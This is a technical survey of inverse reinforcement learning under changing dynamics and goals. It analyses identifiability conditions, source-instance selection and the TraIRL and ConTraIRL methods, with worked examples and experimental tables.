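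Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step. Two states are also linked if a chain of such links connects them. The decomposability condition requires every state to be linked to every other. A robot that can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell on a connected grid meets this condition, because each cell leads both to itself and to its neighbours. The function f must have the same value at all linked states, so under this condition it is a constant c, and r′ = r − (1 − γ)c.

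A second theorem gives the converse. If a reward has the same optimal policy as a state-only true reward under all possible dynamics, it must also depend only on the state. This is because a reward for an action can suit one set of dynamics but mislead the agent under another, as in the earlier example of the ant pushing with its disabled legs.

The main theorem needs a stronger condition when chance affects the next state. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's sources, the next state is 0 with probability 75% and 1 with probability 25%, whatever the agent does. The two states are linked because either can follow any state. But since actions don't affect the next state, the true reward and its negative have the same soft-optimal policy, which is to choose actions at random. Both rewards depend only on the state, yet they differ by more than a constant.

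The proof fails because it wrongly claims that "all successor states from s must have the same potential". In a counterexample with γ = 0.9, f is 4.5 in state 0 and 6.5 in state 1. The expected value of f in the next state is 5 for every action, so f satisfies the equation even though it is not constant.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also object to the linking condition. In their example, a middle state leads to itself and to each of two other states with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave those two. The middle state links all three, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward remains undetermined. They propose instead that the rank of the matrix P − I should be one less than the number of states, where P contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. The two-state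 source also meets this condition, since its P − I has rank 1, so the condition is still too weak. P averages over the expert's actions, which hides whether those actions have different effects.

With n states, the equation has only constant solutions f only if the differences between the next-state probabilities of pairs of actions in the same state include n − 1 linearly independent ones. In deterministic problems, this is the same as linking every state. In the two-state source, all the differences are zero, so it fails the condition.

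Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the expert maximises reward alone while the learner gets a bonus for randomness as well, the reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour contains an extra term that depends on the source's dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus and using SAC only in the target. In TraIRL's experiments, both the experts and the learners train with SAC, which should avoid most of this mismatch. A human demonstrator might not be maximising either objective.

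The theorem describes an ideal case. Ni and colleagues restate it for f-IRL and call the linking condition mild, but on the ant with shrunken front legs, a policy trained on f-IRL's reward earned less than half the return of one trained on the true reward. The theorem assumes the policies agree in every state, including those that no demonstration visits. The ant's true reward also penalizes large torques, so it does not depend on the state alone.

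### Can an abstraction supply the missing links?

Gui and Doshi claim that TraIRL's abstract states satisfy the linking condition even when the full states do not. No term in TraIRL's losses tests for this condition or favors it. Gui and Doshi support the claim with a three-state example. The agent moves from A to B for a reward of 0, from B to C for a reward of 1, and from C back to B for a reward of 0. No state leads to A, so the full states are not all linked. They then merge A and B into a single state Z and conclude that the smaller problem meets the condition.

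The example does not meet the condition as presented. The agent alternates between the two remaining states, and neither state can lead to both in one step. Counting the move from A to B as a step from Z to itself would link the two states, but no real state lets the agent choose between staying in Z and leaving it. The agent never has a choice in this example, so its behaviour fits every possible reward.

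The merger also combines A, where the reward is 0, with B, where it is 1. Any abstract reward must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, which makes the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Gui and Doshi may have meant to merge A and C, which both lead to B for a reward of 0. That merger would preserve the rewards, but the two remaining states would still only alternate.

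An abstraction can help to identify a reward if the true reward is equal in the states it merges. In a different example, a walker alternates between left and right steps and chooses its speed before each one. All the left-step states are linked to each other, and so are the right-step states, but no state can lead to both a left and a right step. Adding 1 to the reward for every left step therefore changes nothing in the source, where every second step is a left one. In a target instance where the walker can also hop on its left foot, the altered reward would encourage it to hop. If φ keeps the speed and drops the foot, left and right steps at the same speed must have the same reward, which rules out the alteration.

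### Bounds on the policy trained in the target

Two results from 2026 bound how much return the target policy can lose. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider one source and one target, with recorded transitions from both. Their reward can depend on the action, so the source data alone don't determine it. They resolve this by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. In a medical problem, for example, one might assume that giving no treatment earns a reward of 0 in every state. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong reward.

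The analysis compares two ways of using the data. The usual way, which TraIRL also follows, is to learn the reward in the source and then treat it as fixed in the target. Errors from the source pass directly into the target policy's estimated values. The alternative is to solve the equations for the source and the target together, which cancels the largest part of that effect. Tests in a simulator of sepsis patients agreed with this analysis.

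The guarantee requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy uses. Data from ants with different disabled legs is unlikely to meet this requirement if the full state is used. Dropping the leg positions from the state could help, for the same reason that it lowered the ratio C between target and source densities, but Hao and colleagues do not learn an abstraction.

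The bound by Villin and colleagues does not need this coverage. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known amount of randomness. After N demonstrations across several sources, and enough of them to get a reliable first estimate, the loss in any target is at most of the order of

D/N + g · B²

apart from logarithmic factors. D depends on how many independent combinations of the reward weights the sources can reveal and on how noisy the demonstrations are. B is an upper limit on the size of the weights. The quantity g measures how strongly the best policy in the target depends on combinations that no source reveals.

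More demonstrations reduce only the D/N term. In the example with two doors, the single source reveals nothing about the difference between the goal and the dead end, so the whole loss comes from the g · B² term. The combinations that an instance can reveal depend on its dynamics and features, not on the reward, so an engineer with a model of the target can check whether g is zero before collecting any demonstrations. Theorem 2 allows no such check, because one of its conditions refers to a target expert.

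The bound covers only problems with finitely many states and features fixed in advance. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a reward network as the features, but they leave this to future work. Learned features would also weaken the check on g. If training dropped the delivery robot's distance to people from the features because the source buildings were empty, no weighting of the remaining features would represent the expert's wish to avoid people. The calculation could then give g = 0 for a crowded building even though the reward was wrong there.

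## How many source instances are needed, and which ones

In the bound by Villin and colleagues, more demonstrations reduce one part of the loss, but only better-chosen sources reduce the other. An engineer therefore has to decide how many instances to observe an expert in, and which ones. The simplest choice is a single source instance, which Gui and Doshi tried on the Half Cheetah.

### One source at a time

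Gui and Doshi learned a separate reward from each of the three versions of the robot. They then trained new policies on each reward in all three versions. The table gives returns under the true reward.

| Reward learned from | Tested with rear leg disabled | Tested with front leg disabled | Tested with both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
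| Both legs working | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Expert | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

Each reward produced at least 96% of the expert's return in the instance it came from. When the rewards were transferred between the two disabled versions, returns fell to 10% and 16% of the expert's. Gui and Doshi attribute the drop to each reward having to reproduce only one expert's state density, which doesn't ensure that it suits any other instance.

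A more specific reason, suggested by the table, is that the training data can lack movement in the leg the new robot needs. A robot with a disabled rear leg runs on its front leg alone, so its data contain almost none of the rear-leg movement that a robot with a disabled front leg depends on. The same thing happened to the ant whose only working leg had hardly moved in the sources. The intact runner moves both legs, and the reward learned from it was the only one to earn more than half of the expert's return in both of the other versions. If an engineer can use only one source, these figures favour the most capable robot.

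Learning from both disabled versions together lowered the return in those two sources by 10% and 18%, but raised it on the intact robot to 5,835, compared with 3,352 from the better single source. If the older figure of 4,746 is used instead of 5,835, the gain is still 42%.

### What one expert leaves open

More data from the same source would not fully solve the problem. Suppose an engineer knew the expert's policy π exactly, in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the rewards for which π is soft-optimal are exactly those of the form

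r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′, λ is the weight on the randomness bonus, and v is any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and v is then the expert's value function under that reward. The last two terms amount to potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

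Because of this freedom, the expert's behavior can't always show whether its reward depends on the state or the button. In the two-button example, left leads to state A (worth 1) and right to state B (worth 0). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert presses left 71% of the time in both states. Adding 1 to v(B) in the formula turns the true reward into one that gives 1 for pressing left and 0.1 for pressing right, in either state. An expert with this second reward also presses left 71% of the time, although its reward depends only on the button.

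A second instance with the buttons reversed separates the two. There, an expert who wants to be in A presses right 71% of the time, while one who wants to press left still presses left. The table lists the changes to the reward that can't be detected from each instance, where v(B) changes by x in the first instance and by y in the second.

| State and button | Undetected in the first instance | Undetected with buttons reversed |
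|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | −0.9y |
| A, right | −0.9x | 0 |
| B, left | x | 0.1y |
| B, right | 0.1x | y |

Adding the same constant c to every reward also goes undetected. The first three rows therefore require a change that goes undetected with both experts to satisfy 0 = −0.9y + c, −0.9x = c and x = 0.1y + c. The first two equations give x = −y, and the first and third give x = y, so x and y are both zero. This leaves only the constant, which affects no policy.

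### When two sources are enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this calculation into a general test. Write T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two instances, and I for the identity matrix. For each action, put I − γT¹ₐ and I − γT²ₐ side by side, and then stack the results for all actions. Two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

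rank = 2n − 1

The matrix has 2n columns because each instance has its own unknown value function, and the required rank is one less than that because of the constant. For the two buttons, the rank is 3, as required. Observing the first instance twice would give a rank of only 2. Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to check.

Two sources can therefore be enough however many states there are, and the difference between them need not be large. Rolland and colleagues drew random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions 100 times, and every draw passed. On a grid of 100 cells, two instances were enough when the agent's moves went astray with probability 20% in one and 40% in the other.

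The dynamics don't have to differ if the experts discount the future differently. In the original two-button instance, an impatient expert with γ = 0.5 presses left 62% of the time if it wants to be in A, but still 71% of the time if it wants to press left. Rolland and colleagues note that two discounts suffice under the same condition that lets a single expert reveal a state-only reward.

No number of experts can determine the reward completely if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of the agent and the rest of the state. Suppose a timer controls the lights in every source building. A delivery robot would behave identically whether or not it earned a bonus for each step with the lights on. This ambiguity is harmless in a target building where a timer also controls the lights, but it matters in one where the robot can reach the light switch.

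Rolland and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker goal than recovering the full reward. Two sources are enough for a particular target if every reward that fits both source experts leads to an optimal policy in that target. Adding the target as a third instance adds n unknowns to the matrix, one for each entry of its value function. If its equations also raise the rank by n, an expert in the target would reveal nothing new, and the two sources suffice. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward that fits both sources does not lead to an optimal policy in the target.

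Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind, an exogenous variable, pushes the agent one extra step. After four experts, each facing a different mix of wind directions, further experts added no information. The reward was still undetermined, but a policy trained on the recovered reward under a new mix of winds was optimal. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind direction can take.

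Knowing which features the reward depends on further reduces the number of sources needed. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates at random, two sources gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed. The true reward was a weighted sum of three features: output, existing capital and new investment. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to these features, the same two sources determined it exactly. In the two-button example, an engineer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can rule out the button reward after observing one expert. A good abstraction should reduce the number of sources needed in the same way, provided that the true reward depends only on the abstraction's features.

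### Sources that differ too little

The rank test assumes that the engineer knows each expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that when policies and transition probabilities are estimated from data, the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-state example that passes the rank test but still allows a reward with the wrong sign. They replace the pass-or-fail test with a graded measure.

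They treat the changes that one expert cannot reveal as a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and measure the angles between the subspaces of two sources. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is greater than zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If each source expert loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

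ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

in any target, where η and σ depend on the form of the randomness bonus and on the problem.

For the original and the reversed buttons, θ₂ is 84 degrees. Suppose instead that the buttons in the second source work normally 90% of the time and in reverse the other 10%. The rank is still 3, but θ₂ is only 6 degrees, and with the same η and σ the guaranteed loss is about 150 times larger. The number of demonstrations their algorithm needs is proportional to 1/ε̂², so making up for the small angle with data alone would take about 150², or more than 20,000, times as many.

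The bound is most useful for comparing pairs of sources, because its values are far too pessimistic. With the usual entropy bonus at weight 1, γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor that multiplies ε̂ exceeds a trillion. In the paper's grid experiments, transfer was much better than the bound guarantees. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind grew stronger, the angle widened and the learned reward transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. Even so, the experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert.

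Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound for a single source, which grows with the largest angle between that source and the target. The two results lead to different choices of source. An engineer who knows the target well can observe one expert in a very similar instance, but an engineer preparing for unknown targets should pick sources that differ from each other as much as possible.

### Choosing the next demonstration

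Villin and colleagues study a setting where an engineer has a list of available instances and can choose the one in which the expert demonstrates next. This suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. As in their bound, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so learning it means finding the weights.

For each instance, Villin and colleagues calculate how much the optimal policy changes when the weights change slightly in each direction, meaning each particular combination of weight changes. They call this the information that the instance provides. If the policy does not change at all, no number of demonstrations in that instance can reveal that combination. This happens when the change in weights amounts to potential shaping or affects only states that the agent cannot reach. The remaining directions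 form the instance's identifiable subspace, and the subspaces of all the available instances together contain everything the engineer can learn.

The selection rule compares what an instance would add with what the demonstrations have already provided:

gain = largest value, over all directions, of (information from the instance) / (information collected so far)

Suppose the engineer has collected 100 units of information about the first of two weights but only 2 about the second. One instance would add 10 units about the first weight and none about the second, so its gain is 10/100 = 0.1. Another would add 1 unit about each, and its gain is 1/2 = 0.5. The rule picks the second instance, although it provides less information in total.

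A large gain also indicates where the learned reward may do badly. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in an instance is at most its gain times a measure of the remaining uncertainty. An instance has a large gain when its best policy depends on weights the engineer still knows poorly, so the rule places the demonstration where the guarantee is weakest.

The information depends on the true weights, which the learner is still trying to estimate. Villin and colleagues therefore use two phases. During a warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each available instance in turn, until the estimated weights are close enough to the true ones. The learner then repeatedly selects the instance with the largest estimated gain, observes a demonstration and updates the weights. If the expert cannot wait for each choice, the engineer can select all the instances in advance by setting the weights to zero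 in the calculation.

After the warm-up, halving the part of the guaranteed loss that data can reduce takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis. Adding instances to the list does not slow this rate, a guarantee that simple rotation lacks. If one instance out of 100 is informative and the others duplicate each other, rotation collects 99% of the demonstrations from duplicates.

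If the target is not on the list of instances, the bias term in their bound remains, and the engineer can reduce it only by adding a different instance.

### What careful selection gained

Villin and colleagues first tested the rule on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method could choose among ten instances and received 100 demonstrations. They used two kinds of set, one in which all pairs of instances differed about equally and one in which some instances were similar and others were very unlike the rest. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen instances, multiplied by 100.

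| How the demonstrations were chosen and used | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Largest gain after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Rotation through all ten instances | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One instance, reward learned | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One instance, policy copied by behaviour cloning | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly varied sets, almost all of the improvement came from using a variety of instances. Rotating through ten instances instead of using one cut the loss by more than 80%, and the selection rule did only slightly better than rotation. In the unevenly varied sets, the rule's loss was about a third lower than rotation's. The rule mostly selected instances whose rewards transferred well to the others, and the one least like the rest.

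With only one source instance, copying the expert's policy worked better than learning a reward and training on it. The rewards in these tests could depend on the action, so a single source left them open to the confusion between places and buttons described above.

The second test used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and a different layout of walls. The agent earned a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. With the largest-gain rule from the start, 20 demonstrations gave as low a worst-case loss over the mazes as 100 demonstrations in rotation, one per maze. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations, because it used the first third of its demonstrations for the warm-up.

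The version without a warm-up performs better in both tests, but the theorem does not cover it. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown weights, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. They suggest that the selection rule may not need a warm-up because it already tends to first pick instances that reveal new directions.

The rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. In a solvable maze, an expert who walks down a corridor towards a goal may value only the goal, or the corridor as well. In an open maze with no reachable goal, a soft-optimal expert moves completely at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward, because it would spend more time in a cell it valued more. An instance can therefore be a useful source even if its task is impossible.

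This depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might search systematically for a way out, or give up and stand still, and the learner would interpret either behaviour as a preference for certain cells. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the expert is from optimal, but the experts in their experiments were simulated and followed the model exactly. An engineer with human demonstrators would do better to start with solvable instances.

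### Acting on a reward that is still ambiguous

Often the engineer cannot add another source instance, and several rewards still fit the data. One option is to choose among them by assumption. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, then focus on making the best use of limited data.

The proposed method solves the source and target equations together, which corrects an error in the source solution. The usual method solves the source equation first and passes that error on to the target. For example, suppose the source equation is q = 0.1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 1, but the fitted value is 1.2. Putting 1.2 into the right-hand side gives 1.18, which is 0.02 below the fitted value. Errors in this equation accumulate by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the correction is −0.02 × 10 = −0.2, which brings the value back to 1. Neither method corrects errors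 in the estimated transition probabilities.

Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis patients with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, assuming that the reward for giving no treatment was known. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment decisions hardly improved, with lost return falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. The advantage of solving the equations together in estimating values was largest when source data were scarce.

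Neither method protects against a false assumption. In the two-button example, suppose the engineer assumes that pressing right has a reward of 0 in both states. The only reward that fits both the expert's behavior and this assumption is a reward for pressing left. With perfect data, both methods would recover this reward, and in the target, where the buttons are reversed, the agent would keep pressing left and stay in B.

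Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli instead look for a reward that is a reasonable choice whichever of the candidates is true. Two of their papers, both cited by Villin and colleagues, study experts without a randomness bonus. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), they use the centroid, or average, of the rewards that fit. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2026), they seek a choice that is robust to the ambiguity about which reward is true.

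In the two-button example, suppose the candidates are the place reward, the button reward and every mixture of the two. Their average is the half-and-half mixture. In the target with reversed buttons, every policy earns the same return under this average, so a soft-optimal agent presses at random. It then loses 4.5 compared with the best policy, whether the true reward is for being in A or for pressing left. Committing to either of these two rewards would lose nothing if it were the true one, but 9 if the other were. Pressing at random therefore also minimizes the worst possible loss.

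The two criteria can disagree, and both depend on which rewards the engineer allows. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrations come from empty buildings. If the penalty for approaching people could be anything from 0 to 300, the average is 150, and the robot keeps its distance. If the range also includes bonuses of up to 300, the average is 0, and the robot ignores people. Planning for the worst case would still make it keep its distance. The safety of averaging therefore depends mostly on the range the engineer chooses.

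### When the features depend on the sources

All these results take the features as given. In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, the features only label the states and actions, so nothing is compressed. TraIRL instead learns its features from the sources, so each source both narrows down the reward and trains the encoder.

The second function may need more sources than the first. TraIRL's reward depends only on the state, so in a deterministic problem whose states are all linked, one expert with a known policy would be enough to identify the reward. The single-source rewards for the Half Cheetah still failed, probably because the encoder and the reward network had no data on a leg the target robot relied on. Neither the rank condition nor the information gain reveals this problem, since both assume the features mean the same thing in every instance.

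More sources do not always help either. The ant with legs 1 and 3 disabled scored 2,918 as an unseen target after training on two sources, but 2,733 as a source in Gui and Doshi's ten-source experiment. For the ant with legs 0 and 2 disabled, the score fell from 3,157 to 2,775. A shared encoder with 16 features may fit each of ten bodies less well than each of two. The comparison is imperfect because source policies train on a reward that is still changing, whereas target policies train on a finished one. Settling the question would require varying the number of sources while keeping the target and the procedure the same, which Gui and Doshi did not do.

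Active selection would also be harder with learned features. Each new source changes the encoder, so weights estimated from earlier demonstrations would refer to features that no longer exist. An engineer could recompute the information from all the demonstrations after every change, or train the encoder on a varied first batch of sources, freeze it, and use the selection rule only to refine the reward. Villin and colleagues have not tested either approach.

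Before collecting demonstrations, an engineer can already run a simpler check on the full state by listing the inputs that will vary in the target, such as the angles of each working leg, and confirming that each varies in at least one source. The two disabled Half Cheetahs together pass this check for the intact robot, but neither passes alone. The check would also have predicted the failure on the ant that had to run on leg 0. Passing does not guarantee transfer, because inputs that vary separately in the sources may occur in new combinations in the target.

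## When the goal changes as well as the dynamics

A target can combine a known body with a goal that appears in the sources only with other bodies. For example, an engineer might have demonstrations of a damaged robot running forward and a healthy robot running backward, but need the damaged robot to run backward. TraIRL's running experiments did not have this problem. Every robot had to run forward, so features could ignore all the differences between the sources without losing relevant information. If the sources also differ in their goals, such features ignore the goal too.

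### Why one shared abstraction fails

Suppose one source ant runs forward and another runs backward at the same speed. TraIRL must score both with a single reward R(φ(s)). If φ records direction, no single reward can fit both experts, because forward motion needs a high score in the first source and a low one in the second. If φ records only speed, the reward can fit both, but it scores running forward and running backward equally, so it gives an ant that must run forward in a new instance no incentive to choose the right direction.

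There is a general result of this kind for classifiers. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that when label proportions differ between the source and the target, making features look alike in both conflicts with accuracy. Suppose 30% of the source photos and 70% of the target photos show cats, but the features have the same distribution in both. A classifier that uses these features must label the same share p of photos as cats in both. Its error rate is at least |p − 30%| in the source and |p − 70%| in the target, so the two rates add up to at least 40%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match features in this way are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. The direction of running has the same role here as the label, although a reward is not a classifier.

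Gui and Doshi list this among TraIRL's limitations. They warn that the abstraction may suppress features that are critical in the target. Their example is the itch-scratching task, where they had to add a bonus for reaching the goal.

Adding the goal as an input to the reward removes the contradiction between the two ants. The method must still separate what it has learned about each goal from what it has learned about each body, or it will not generalize to new combinations of goal and body.

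### Known parts in a new combination

Gui and colleagues designed ConTraIRL, published in June 2026, for targets whose dynamics and goal each appear in some source but never together. The instances form a grid with one row for each kind of dynamics and one column for each goal. This is the grid for the Half Cheetah:

| Working legs | Run forward | Run backward | Walk forward | Walk backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
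| Front leg only | source | source | **target** | source |
| Back leg only | source | **target** | source | source |
| Both legs | **target** | source | source | source |

Every target task has source tasks in both its row and its column. For example, when the target is to make a healthy robot run forward, the sources include a healthy robot running backward, a healthy robot walking, and damaged robots running forward.

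The Ant's grid is larger, with 14 rows for every combination of one, two or three working legs and four columns for the directions forward, backward, left and right. Of the 56 instances, 44 are sources and 12 are targets. Each source supplies one expert trajectory, compared with 50 in the original TraIRL experiments.

### Two encoders and a sum of two scores

ConTraIRL replaces the shared encoder with two. The dynamics encoder Φ_d(s, d) takes the state and a dynamics label d and outputs four features. The goal encoder Φ_g(s, g) takes the state and a goal label g and outputs two features.

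A contrastive loss trains both encoders by making the features of matching pairs of expert states more similar than those of other pairs. For the dynamics encoder, two states match if they come from the same body, even if one expert is running forward and the other backward. For the goal encoder, two states match if the experts have the same goal, even if their bodies differ. Each encoder should therefore learn to ignore the factor that the other encodes.

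Matching states must also have the same phase ψ, a label for how far the behaviour has progressed. Without this requirement, the loss could pull together the start and end of a feeding movement just because the same robot performed both.

The learner also receives a few expert states from the target, called anchors. By default, these are a random 20% of the states in one target trajectory. An anchor from the healthy robot running forward is paired with states of healthy robots in the dynamics encoder and with states of robots running forward in the goal encoder. The anchors connect the new combination to the sources that share its dynamics or its goal.

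A second loss separates experts from learners. Let a be the dot product of two expert states' features, and b the dot product of an expert state's features and a learner state's features. With one learner state per comparison, the loss for each encoder is the average of

log(1 + exp((b − a)/0.07))

If the learner's state looks just like an expert's, a equals b and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when a is 0.50 and b is 0.36. All three states must have the same phase and, depending on the encoder, either the same dynamics or the same goal.

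The reward compares a state with the average expert. Write z_d(ψ) for the average dynamics features of experts with dynamics d at phase ψ, and z_g(ψ) for the average goal features of experts with goal g at that phase. Then

R(s, d, g, ψ) = Φ_d(s, d) · z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s, g) · z_g(ψ)

As an example with two features in each encoder, suppose the averages are z_d = (0.8, 0.4) for this body and z_g = (0.9, 0) for running forward. A learner's state has dynamics features (0.6, 0.8), so the first dot product is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. The second depends on the goal features:

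| Learner's motion | Goal features | Second dot product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Left | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Backward | (−1, 0) | −0.90 | −0.10 |

The first dot product is higher when the agent moves as an expert with this body would, and the second is higher when it moves in the right direction. For a new combination of dynamics and goal, ConTraIRL adds a dynamics score learned from one set of sources to a goal score learned from another.

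Training alternates between updating the encoders, recomputing the expert averages and improving the policies with SAC. The anchors help train the encoders, so training uses the target from the start. Gui and Doshi's original version of TraIRL finished learning the reward before using the target. One ConTraIRL run for the Ant takes 26 hours on a desktop computer.

### Matching each factor separately

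Gui and colleagues prove a theorem about how this reward compares experts and learners. Consider all encoders whose feature vectors have length at most 1, and let D be the largest gap in average reward that any of them can create between the two. Let TV_d be the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's state densities for a given body and phase. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two densities assign to the same set of states. TV_g is the corresponding distance for a given goal and phase. The theorem states that

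¼ (TV_d + TV_g) ≤ D ≤ 2 (TV_d + TV_g)

For example, if both distances are 0.2, D lies between 0.1 and 0.8. If D is zero, both distances are zero. So if no encoder can distinguish the learner from the expert, the learner has matched the expert's state density for that body and for that goal.

The encoders do not maximise D exactly. The proof that the second loss maximises D replaces log(1 + exp(x)) with the straight line log 2 + x/2, which is accurate only when x is near zero. Because the loss divides by 0.07, even modest gaps are too large for this approximation. Widening the gap between a and b from 0.14 to 0.28 lowers the actual loss by 0.11 but lowers the straight line by 1. The loss still pushes experts and learners apart, but only weakly once they are moderately far apart.

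A more serious weakness is that the density for each body pools all the goals, and the density for each goal pools all the bodies. Matching both does not ensure that any single combination is right. Suppose the only state variable is whether an ant faces north or south. With body 1, the expert faces north to run forward and south to run backward, and with body 2 it does the reverse. The expert then faces north half the time for each body and half the time for each goal. A learner that faces the wrong way in all four combinations has the same pooled densities, so D is zero.

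The reward cannot express the right behaviour in this example either. Let p₁ and p₂ be the extra dynamics scores for facing north with the first and second body, and let q_F and q_B be the extra goal scores for facing north when running forward and backward. To match the experts' choices, p₁ + q_F and p₂ + q_B must be positive, and p₁ + q_B and p₂ + q_F must be negative. This is impossible because both pairs add up to p₁ + p₂ + q_F + q_B, which cannot be both positive and negative.

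The example is artificial, but when Fu and colleagues disabled an ant's front legs, the best orientation did depend on the body. A sum of two scores can represent each body's preferred orientation if that preference is the same for every goal, but not if body and goal interact as they do in the example.

According to the corollary for the target, a policy trained there matches the experts' average features. This requires perfect invariance and a policy that can achieve the match. Perfect invariance means that the dynamics features do not change at all with the goal, and the goal features do not change with the body. The corollary therefore assumes the invariance that the contrastive loss is supposed to produce. Even if the average features match, the returns are guaranteed to be equal only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

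### Returns in the new combinations

Gui and colleagues compared ConTraIRL with six methods on four simulated robots, averaging over 25 random seeds. The six were TraIRL, I2L, RIME, SFM, C-AIRL (a version of AIRL-ME that receives the labels) and PCIL, which also learns contrastive features but does not separate dynamics from goals. All the methods received the same demonstrations, anchors and labels. The returns below are percentages of the expert's.

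| Method | Ant | Half Cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 57% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| I2L | 52% | 63% | 65% | 89% |
| RIME | 76% | 88% | 85% | 84% |
| C-AIRL | 82% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| SFM | 88% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| PCIL | 89% | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| ConTraIRL | 93% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

When only the dynamics changed, TraIRL and ConTraIRL both reached 96% to 98%. The change of goal therefore accounts for nearly all of TraIRL's drop in performance.

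The table is weaker evidence that separate encoders are necessary. SFM and PCIL do not separate the dynamics from the goal, yet one or the other comes within 3 to 7 percentage points of ConTraIRL on every robot. TraIRL's low returns must have some further cause, since C-AIRL also receives the dynamics and goal together and does much better.

Removing the separation from ConTraIRL had a much larger effect. With a single encoder for both factors, its return fell to 27% on the Ant, 59% on the Half Cheetah and 58% on the Walker. The Ant result is less than half of TraIRL's, so it probably reflects how badly the rest of ConTraIRL works with one encoder, rather than the limits of single encoders in general. Ignoring the phase when forming pairs reduced the returns less, to between 82% and 90%.

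The Swimmer, a chain of jointed segments that moves through a fluid, has only three sources. One swims backward using joint 1, another forward using joint 2, and the third backward using both joints. No body appears with two goals, so only pairs of states that include an anchor can train the dynamics encoder to ignore the goal. ConTraIRL still reached 97%, its highest percentage on any robot, which suggests that the anchors contribute a lot.

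### How separate the features are

In plots of the learned dynamics features, states cluster by body, with the goals mixed within each cluster. In the goal features, they cluster by goal, with the bodies mixed. But each encoder receives its own factor's label as an input, so it could form these clusters without extracting anything from the state.

In a more informative test, Gui and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each encoder's features to check whether those features still reveal the other factor. They found traces of the body in the goal features and of the goal in the dynamics features. This falls short of the perfect invariance that the corollary assumes, although the returns show that a policy can do well despite these traces.

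### Feeding, drinking and scratching around a pillar

Gui and colleagues also tested ConTraIRL in Assistive Gym, where a robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch, while avoiding a pillar placed in one of ten positions around the robot. Some of the 30 combinations of goal and pillar position served as targets. ConTraIRL completed the task in 62% of attempts, compared with 4% for TraIRL.

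The 4% contrasts with Gui and Doshi's earlier drinking experiment, in which TraIRL reached 83% to 97% of the expert's return without any demonstration of drinking. But the earlier robot did not have to avoid a pillar, and it may have received a bonus for reaching the goal. Gui and Doshi also measured return instead of success, and a robot can earn a good return by moving the cup close to the mouth without completing the task. Reporting both measures for the same policies would show how much each difference matters.

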